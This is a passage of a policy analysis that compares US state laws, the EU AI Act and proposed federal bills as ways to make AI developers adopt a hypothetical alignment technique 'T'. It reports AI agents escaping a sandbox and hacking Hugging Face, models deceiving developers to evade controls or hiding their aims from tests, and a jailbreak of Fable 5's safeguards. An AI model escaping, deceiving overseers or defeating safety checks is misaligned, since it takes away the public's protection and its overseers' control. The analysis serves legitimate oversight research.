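The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The law covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, so it addresses the danger T is meant to reduce.

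The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations, using outside assessors, and managing the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The statute doesn't specify how effective the mitigations must be.

The first subject on the list comes closest to covering T. The developer must describe how it approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices". If T had become such a practice, California's attorney general could argue that a framework rejecting it was not a real plan to mitigate catastrophic risk, and the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. The developer could reply that it had described its approach, which was to do without T. That is probably the better argument, because the legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency". If the developer's rivals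 were also leaving T out, there would be no industry consensus to incorporate, whatever the experts thought.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that under the law a company basically has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group had just accused OpenAI of failing to do even that when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

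The law is much stronger against a developer that has promised to use T. Even if nobody is hurt, the developer violates the law by breaking its own framework or by making a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. But it can change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so it could apparently drop T, release the model, and publish the change afterwards. It must also publish a report by the day of release, summarizing its risk assessments and the steps it took under the framework, and a reader might notice that T was missing. A developer that never mentions T has no such promise to break, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

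SB 53 makes it easier to discover that a developer has left T out. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. They may go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no rule. The final amendments removed contractors from this protection, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

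The same amendments narrowed the duty to report "critical safety incidents". Most categories now require actual harm, such as death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

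In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state would then learn about a dangerous model sooner, but the changes would not require anyone to use T.

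Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The maximum was $10 million before the final amendments.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and adhere to frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that rule, a developer that openly declined T would have been in serious legal trouble. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she negotiated amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis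 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The original RAISE Act bill also set higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million, and the attorney general can sue but private citizens cannot, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

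The rulemaking power in the New York law could matter more for T than the law's fines. The legislature gave that power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A rule that made every developer use T would probably exceed the statute, which is about plans and disclosure. But without new legislation, the office might be able to make each framework state whether the developer uses T and, if not, why. A developer that refused to use T would then have to defend its refusal in public or make a false statement.

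Illinois's SB 315 has similar framework duties and also allows penalties of up to $3 million for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York and Illinois both require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois's main addition is the independent audit, which begins in 2028. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its framework could catch a developer that promised T and left it out, but would find nothing wrong if the framework openly rejected T.

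### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US threshold.

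Article 55 of the act requires the provider of such a model to test it, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Unlike the American laws, the duty to mitigate requires the provider to reduce the risk, not merely describe a plan for doing so. The act's preamble lists problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention, so this duty covers the problem T addresses.

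A developer that openly declined T would probably be in violation of the act, though no court has yet decided how much mitigation the act requires. The act sets no numerical level of safety and names no method, so the developer could argue that its other precautions reduced the risk just as much. But experts agree that a model without T is materially more dangerous. The developer would have to explain why it left a known risk in place when it knew how to reduce it, and wanting to release three months earlier would be a poor explanation.

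The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta announced it wouldn't, must show compliance in another adequate way. The code's safety chapter requires a developer to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and to proceed with development, release or use only if the model stays within that limit. The developer must always consider loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that explains its decision.

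The code gives examples of mitigations, such as filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model to behave more safely, but does not require any particular one. This part of the code resembles the state laws because the developer sets its own limit, but the AI Office can question whether the limit and the mitigations satisfy Article 55. The act provides for revising the code, so the AI Office could encourage its drafters to add T without new legislation.

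The Commission can do much more than impose fines. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to meet its duties. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require mitigation measures, which could presumably include T. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A developer that ignores any of these demands can be fined for that alone.

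These powers are more certain for models on the market than for models a company uses only internally. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on sale or into service. But Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's "development", so it is unclear how far the Commission can go with internal models.

### The fines and the gain from leaving out T

| Law | Start | Publish a plan | Follow its own plan | Reach a level of safety | Highest fine | Would openly declining T be a violation? |
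|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation | Probably not |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably not |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | $3 million for later violations | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Under the code, to the AI Office | Under the code | Yes, but with no set figure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably |

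If the chance of detection is one in two, only a fine above $4 billion deters a developer from leaving out T. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what the developer earns by releasing the model 65 minutes earlier. Prosecutors would need to prove 4,000 separate violations to reach $4 billion.

It is uncertain how many violations the states could prove. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly limit penalties for a continuing violation to one per day. If a developer broke a promise to use T, and a court counted each day of the three months the developer gained as a new violation, the penalties would total about $91 million in California and about $271 million in New York, or 2 and 7 percent of what deterrence requires.

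The EU's ceiling is much higher but still too low to deter many developers. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the 3 percent ceiling is $1.5 billion. This is less than the $2 billion gain, so the fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain. The ceiling reaches $2 billion at about $67 billion in revenue and $4 billion at about $133 billion. Alphabet, with revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, could face a fine of more than $10 billion. The act uses the previous year's revenue, which favors fast-growing companies. If the company with $50 billion had doubled its revenue in a year, its ceiling would be only $750 million.

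Exclusion from the EU market adds to the cost, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the EU provides a fifth of the developer's profit, and the Commission keeps the model off the market for the three months it takes to apply T. The developer loses $400 million in Europe but keeps selling the model elsewhere. With the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, the total cost is $1.9 billion, which still leaves the developer $100 million ahead. Unlike the fine, however, exclusion gets T into the version sold in Europe, because the developer would otherwise lose that market for good.

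### Lawsuits and investigations so far

The enforcement record is short, and most of it followed the Hugging Face break-in. The American cases rely mainly on laws much older than SB 53.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when it tested models it knew were dangerous, that it broke its own internal policies, and that it misled the public about its precautions. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California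 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The lawsuit came four months after the disclosure, which is fast for a case of this size. But by then a developer that left out T would have gained its full three months, and the court would not have begun to hear the case.

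The complaint also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Unlike a license applicant, a company under investigation gains time by withholding records.

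Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled. ChatGPT is so widely used that 1.6 million violations are conceivable, and the penalty for that many would be $4 billion. The old consumer law could therefore produce a larger penalty than the new AI law.

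Surrendering profits alone would not deter a developer. If the developer has a one-in-two chance of being caught and only has to give back its $2 billion, it still gains $1 billion on average. To deter it, the court would have to add a penalty of more than $2 billion.

Bonta would have a harder case against a developer that openly declined T than against OpenAI, because that developer would have misled nobody. He would have to show that leaving out T was unfair, or that the model was a public nuisance. If he succeeded, the court could order the developer to change how it trains its models. SB 53's penalty section does not mention such orders, but they remain available because the statute provides that its duties do not limit remedies under existing law.

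Four advocacy groups had filed a much broader suit under the Unfair Competition Law four days before Bonta sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). As private plaintiffs, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, which the attorney general doesn't have to do.

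The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received such demands. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices and has not announced charges or asked for a remedy.

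The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Leaving out T might count as unfair even before anyone is hurt. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first offense, but it can order the company to stop and then fine the company for disobeying. Such an order has to be specific. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to maintain reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to apply T would be much easier to defend because it would name the method.

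The European Commission may be the first authority to use a law written for AI. It planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. That was nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission has not said what remedy it would seek, but the AI Act allows it to impose fines, require mitigation or restrict sales.

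The companies' best defense may be the exemption for research and testing. Some lawyers argue that it puts the tests outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). OpenAI attributed the July break-in to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, KQED reported. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption might protect the tests of the pre-release model but not those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the Commission loses the argument over the exemption, it could require T only once a developer puts a model on the market.

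## Orders that stop or correct a particular model

The European Commission can require mitigation or take a model off the market. This power fits neither licensing nor after-the-fact enforcement, because the developer needs no permission to release the model, but the Commission can intervene before harm occurs and can do more than impose a fine. A stop order suspends or restricts a particular model, while a corrective order requires the developer to change something specific about it. Older regulators have used both. The FDA can halt a drug trial with a clinical hold, and the Atomic Energy Commission let the Robinson 2 reactor keep running but ordered tighter limits and a new analysis.

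Such orders burden the industry less than licensing does, because most models would never be subject to one. But the authority has to notice that something is wrong, and usually has to prove it. The US government issued such an order in June 2026, ten days after the White House said it had no plan to license models.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, but held off over concerns that it would "get in the way of" US competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On June 2 he signed a similar version, which set up the voluntary scheme for giving federal agencies access to models before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

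JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House presented this as working "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to a top-down approach under President Biden. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized the order for still letting companies release powerful AI. The order gave the government a way to learn about a new model but no new way to stop one. To stop a model, the government turned to its existing power over exports.

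### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

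At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that the directive cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone.

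According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. Using it, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The Amazon technique was narrow. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments"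 if the standard were applied across the industry.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company on June 26 that the talks had made "significant progress", and the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick then wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). (That is a different matter from the kind of alignment that technique T provides.)

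In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passed the blocked requests to a weaker model. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones warranted a worldwide shutdown.

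Even if the order was unnecessary, it produced a specific safeguard in 18 days without a fine or a lawsuit. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to share news of significant jailbreaks quickly. The pressure came from lost business. At the $22 million a day assumed for technique T, 18 days off the market would cost a developer about $400 million, and the loss would keep growing until the government was satisfied.

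The government would find it harder to get T into a model this way. A developer can train a classifier separately and attach it to a finished model, whereas T takes three months and might require retraining the model. The government could repeat Amazon's technique to check the new classifier, but there may be no equally simple check for T. The classifier also protects against people who misuse the model but does little about a model that pursues aims of its own.

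The government's choice of law also limited the order. An export control directive restricts who may use a model, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. Such a developer would have much less reason to fear future directives. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to evaluate whether they need nationality checks.

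The government also published no standard for when it would act. Anthropic wrote afterward that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. All four criteria concern people misusing a model, so they don't cover a model that deceives its own developer.

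Anthropic did not object to stop orders in principle. It said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

No such statute followed that summer, and the administration kept dealing with companies individually. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. The commitment that Trump and technology executives signed on September 29 left legislation for later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire external safety auditors. They describe approval before release as effectively the administration's current approach, although no statute requires it.

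### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The bill grew out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

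The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The table follows the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill as introduced.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
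| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier |

Only about five companies are in the top tier. The spending test stops a developer with a lot of investment and few customers from avoiding the heavier duties altogether, although a company with almost no revenue would still be in the lowest tier.

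The framework duty is stronger than California's. A large developer would have to incorporate widely accepted methods, whereas SB 53 lets it describe its own approach. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also set minimum requirements for frameworks by rule. If T existed, the under secretary could try to make it one of these requirements, though the rulemaking power is "narrow", according to the summary. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so three months of a single violation would again cost the developer far less than it gained.

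The very large developers would have to let a verifier see unredacted records at any time, so the verifier could find out whether the developer had used T. The government would license the verifiers, but the developers would hire them. (Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they remained independent of the industry.)

The verifier would assess whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to make the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a poor test for precaution T because it depends on whether the model as a whole is worth having. Suppose a model without T has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so its expected harm is $10 billion. If its benefits are $50 billion, the model passes, even though adding T would prevent $9 billion of expected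 harm at a cost of $2 billion. A better benchmark would be whether any further precaution is worth its cost.

### Emergency orders and the November revision

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither Romney's bill nor S. 2938 would let the government stop a model that the developer uses only internally.

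The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would be based on a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to list the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. An order could thus require T indirectly by listing T as a condition.

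The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at an expedited hearing. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal that court's decision.

Disobeying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. If a developer earns $22 million a day from the model, the fine for a single continuing violation would take less than half of that. The bill makes up for this by making willful violations a crime, so executives would also risk prosecution.

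The Secretary could issue an order against any frontier developer, but would be much more likely to hear about problems at the largest ones. Their verifiers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Smaller developers would have no verifier, and the bill as introduced gave the department no power to subpoena their records. The department therefore probably wouldn't discover that a small developer had left out T unless an auditor or an incident report revealed it.

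The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit looks like a response to the Fable 5 directive, but it might not prevent another one, because the government could cite a different national security reason for restricting exports.

As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. Its summary named California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as targets. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Whistleblower reporting matters for T because employees may be the only people who know that a developer skipped T.

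Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision adds the power to order specific corrections, so Commerce could tell a developer to apply T without first shutting the model down. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill also no longer overrides stronger state laws. They describe it as the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills then before Congress, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

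### The other proposals

Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a different bill with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). As of September, the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

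Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would shift an important part of the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to show that it had been careful. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the Secretary has to show that a model is dangerous. The developer's duty resembles the duty of care in negligence law, but the government could enforce it before anyone was injured.

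A reasonable-care standard fits T better than an imminent-danger standard. A developer would struggle to argue that it was reasonable to leave out a technique that prevents far more expected damage than it costs. But whether the duty would cover T depends partly on which risks it includes. Cruz described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats, and a duty limited to those might not cover a model that evades its developer's control for some other purpose.

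The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. In their letter to the Senate that month, ARI and its allies asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for the government rather than the companies to set the safety standards. A duty of care only partly meets the second request, because the developer chooses its precautions first and the government judges them afterward.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and by December 4 it had become a discussion draft. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from the same week, goes further and would require approval before any advanced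 model is released. This makes it a licensing bill in the strict sense, and the absence of T could be a reason to refuse approval.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Outside evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and it was weaker on stop orders. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the order later, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep the model in use while the government made its case to a judge. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise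 enough" and promised to rewrite.

A narrower House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would make companies build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That would help contain a model already out of control, but it would not make a developer use T.

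None of these proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Whether leaving out T would be enough

| Measure | What the government could do | What someone must show | Who must show it | Would the absence of T be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control directive (June 2026) | Cut off foreign nationals | A national security concern, with no published standard | Government | Nobody could know in advance |
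| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Suspend or restrict a model for 45 or 90 days | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary, at a hearing | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Also order specific corrections | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Only if a correction needs less than an imminent risk |
| Senate draft | Demand proof of care; block some models | Reasonable steps | Developer, to the Secretary | Probably, if the duty covers loss of control |
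| SAFE AI Act draft | Block dangerous models | That the model is dangerous | Probably the regulator | Perhaps, depending on the evaluations |
| Anthropic's draft | Block a model through a court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government, to a judge | Probably not |

The original FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from causes that include a model evading control. Read literally, the definition of "imminent" covers a model if the risk exists today, even if the disaster itself is years away. The Secretary could then argue that a model without T has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that this is a present risk.

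The developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, because any model in use that poses a catastrophic risk poses it now. This is the stronger argument, because courts try to give every word in a statute some effect and would hesitate to turn an emergency power into a general power over any model with a material risk.

The Secretary would have a much better case if the model had already done something alarming. If a model without T had escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and then tried to break into a power company's network, the danger would be close, and applying T would be a sensible condition for lifting the order. But a model that conceals its aims may give no such warning. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the industry publication Bureau of AI, makes the related complaint that recent proposals in California and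 Congress assume someone will be able to recognize an imminent catastrophe and act on it.

A corrective order doesn't need as demanding a trigger as a stop order, because it interferes less with the developer's business. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can already require mitigation if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. A US statute could let the Secretary order a correction after finding that a developer omitted a widely accepted safety method that was worth its cost. The Secretary would need to prove only that the method works and that the model lacks it, and experts already agree that it works.

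However, the lower trigger gives developers a weaker incentive to apply T early. If a developer may keep selling the model while it applies T, it still gains the three months and the $2 billion. It eventually applies T, but has no reason to do so before the order arrives.

If the authority suspends a model until T is in place, the developer gains nothing by leaving T out except a head start on its rivals. Suppose the authority stops a model 30 days after its release, and the developer starts work on T only then. The model is off the market for the next three months, the same time the developer would have lost before the release if it had used T from the start. The result is the same if the order comes after 200 days. If the order might never come, the law would need to add a fine, just as it would if the developer only had to surrender its profits.

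The FRONTIER Act's time limits fit T fairly well. A 90-day order would cost the developer about $2 billion, roughly what it gained, and would last about as long as T takes to apply. If the developer waited for the order to expire, the Secretary could renew it with a fresh finding. That finding should be no harder to make than the first, because a model still without T would be just as dangerous.

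## What a reviewer would have to establish, and how early

Before an official can refuse a license because T is missing, or order a developer to apply it, someone has to establish the relevant facts about the model. Drug reviewers have well-tested ways of doing this for drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers whether a similar system could work for frontier models. Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell are more doubtful than most people who cite the agency as an example to follow.

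### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell use "approval regulation" in the strict sense. The regulator's veto makes a company run the tests the regulator wants. It also gives the company a reason to behave well between applications, because most of its future profit depends on products the regulator has not yet approved.

The regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer or customer can alter an AI model after approval by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) or connecting it to other software. The regulator would have to decide how much change makes a new model. Further training might undo T, so a license would need to specify which changes require a new check.

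Drug reviewers also mostly know what can go wrong. Many drugs damage the liver, for example, and a trial can include enough patients to estimate how often this happens. With AI, people may be able to list the possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. They may not even be able to complete the list. Red-teaming tends to look for dangers somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

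A failed drug can sit in a company's storeroom without hurting anyone, but a thief can copy a failed model, and it can harm people who never used it. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, or for the data centers that hold the models.

Their point about uncertainty applies more to a general finding that a model is safe than to a rule about T. A reviewer doesn't need to know the probability of every catastrophe to check for a technique that experts agree makes catastrophes less likely. The problems of altered and stolen models remain with or without T.

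Carpenter and Ezell do not think approval is impossible. Training a frontier model is so expensive that there may never be many developers to watch, and it uses so much computing power that the companies supplying it can notice. Governments could begin with registration and incident reports, and use what they learn to design better tests. Drug regulation developed this way, starting with a 1906 law that let the government act only against drugs already on sale. But it took most of a century, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen while regulators were still learning.

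### Staged approval and safety cases

One reply is to approve a model in stages, as the FDA does with human trials. The developer could ask for permission first to run the model in a sealed test environment, then to use it for routine work inside the company, and then to offer it to selected customers. Unexpected behavior at an early stage would hurt fewer people. But a model that can break out of its test environment can do great damage at the first stage, and one that conceals its aims until it has more access would produce reassuring results until the last stage.

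Another reply is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer gives evidence for each of its claims, and the reviewer looks for weak points. This suits a field without standard tests because the developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient.

Anthropic has published documents that come close to this. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior without anyone noticing is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training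 processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of the finished models.

A developer that had used T would cite it in the analysis of training. If the claim failed without T, a reviewer could reject the safety case even under a law that did not mention T, so a performance standard would have the same effect as a design standard.

However, safety cases can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. But if a model that can recognize tests would defeat both, they could fail together close to one time in ten. A reviewer has to ask whether the claims could fail for the same reason, as well as whether each one is plausible.

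### The evidence a reviewer could have today

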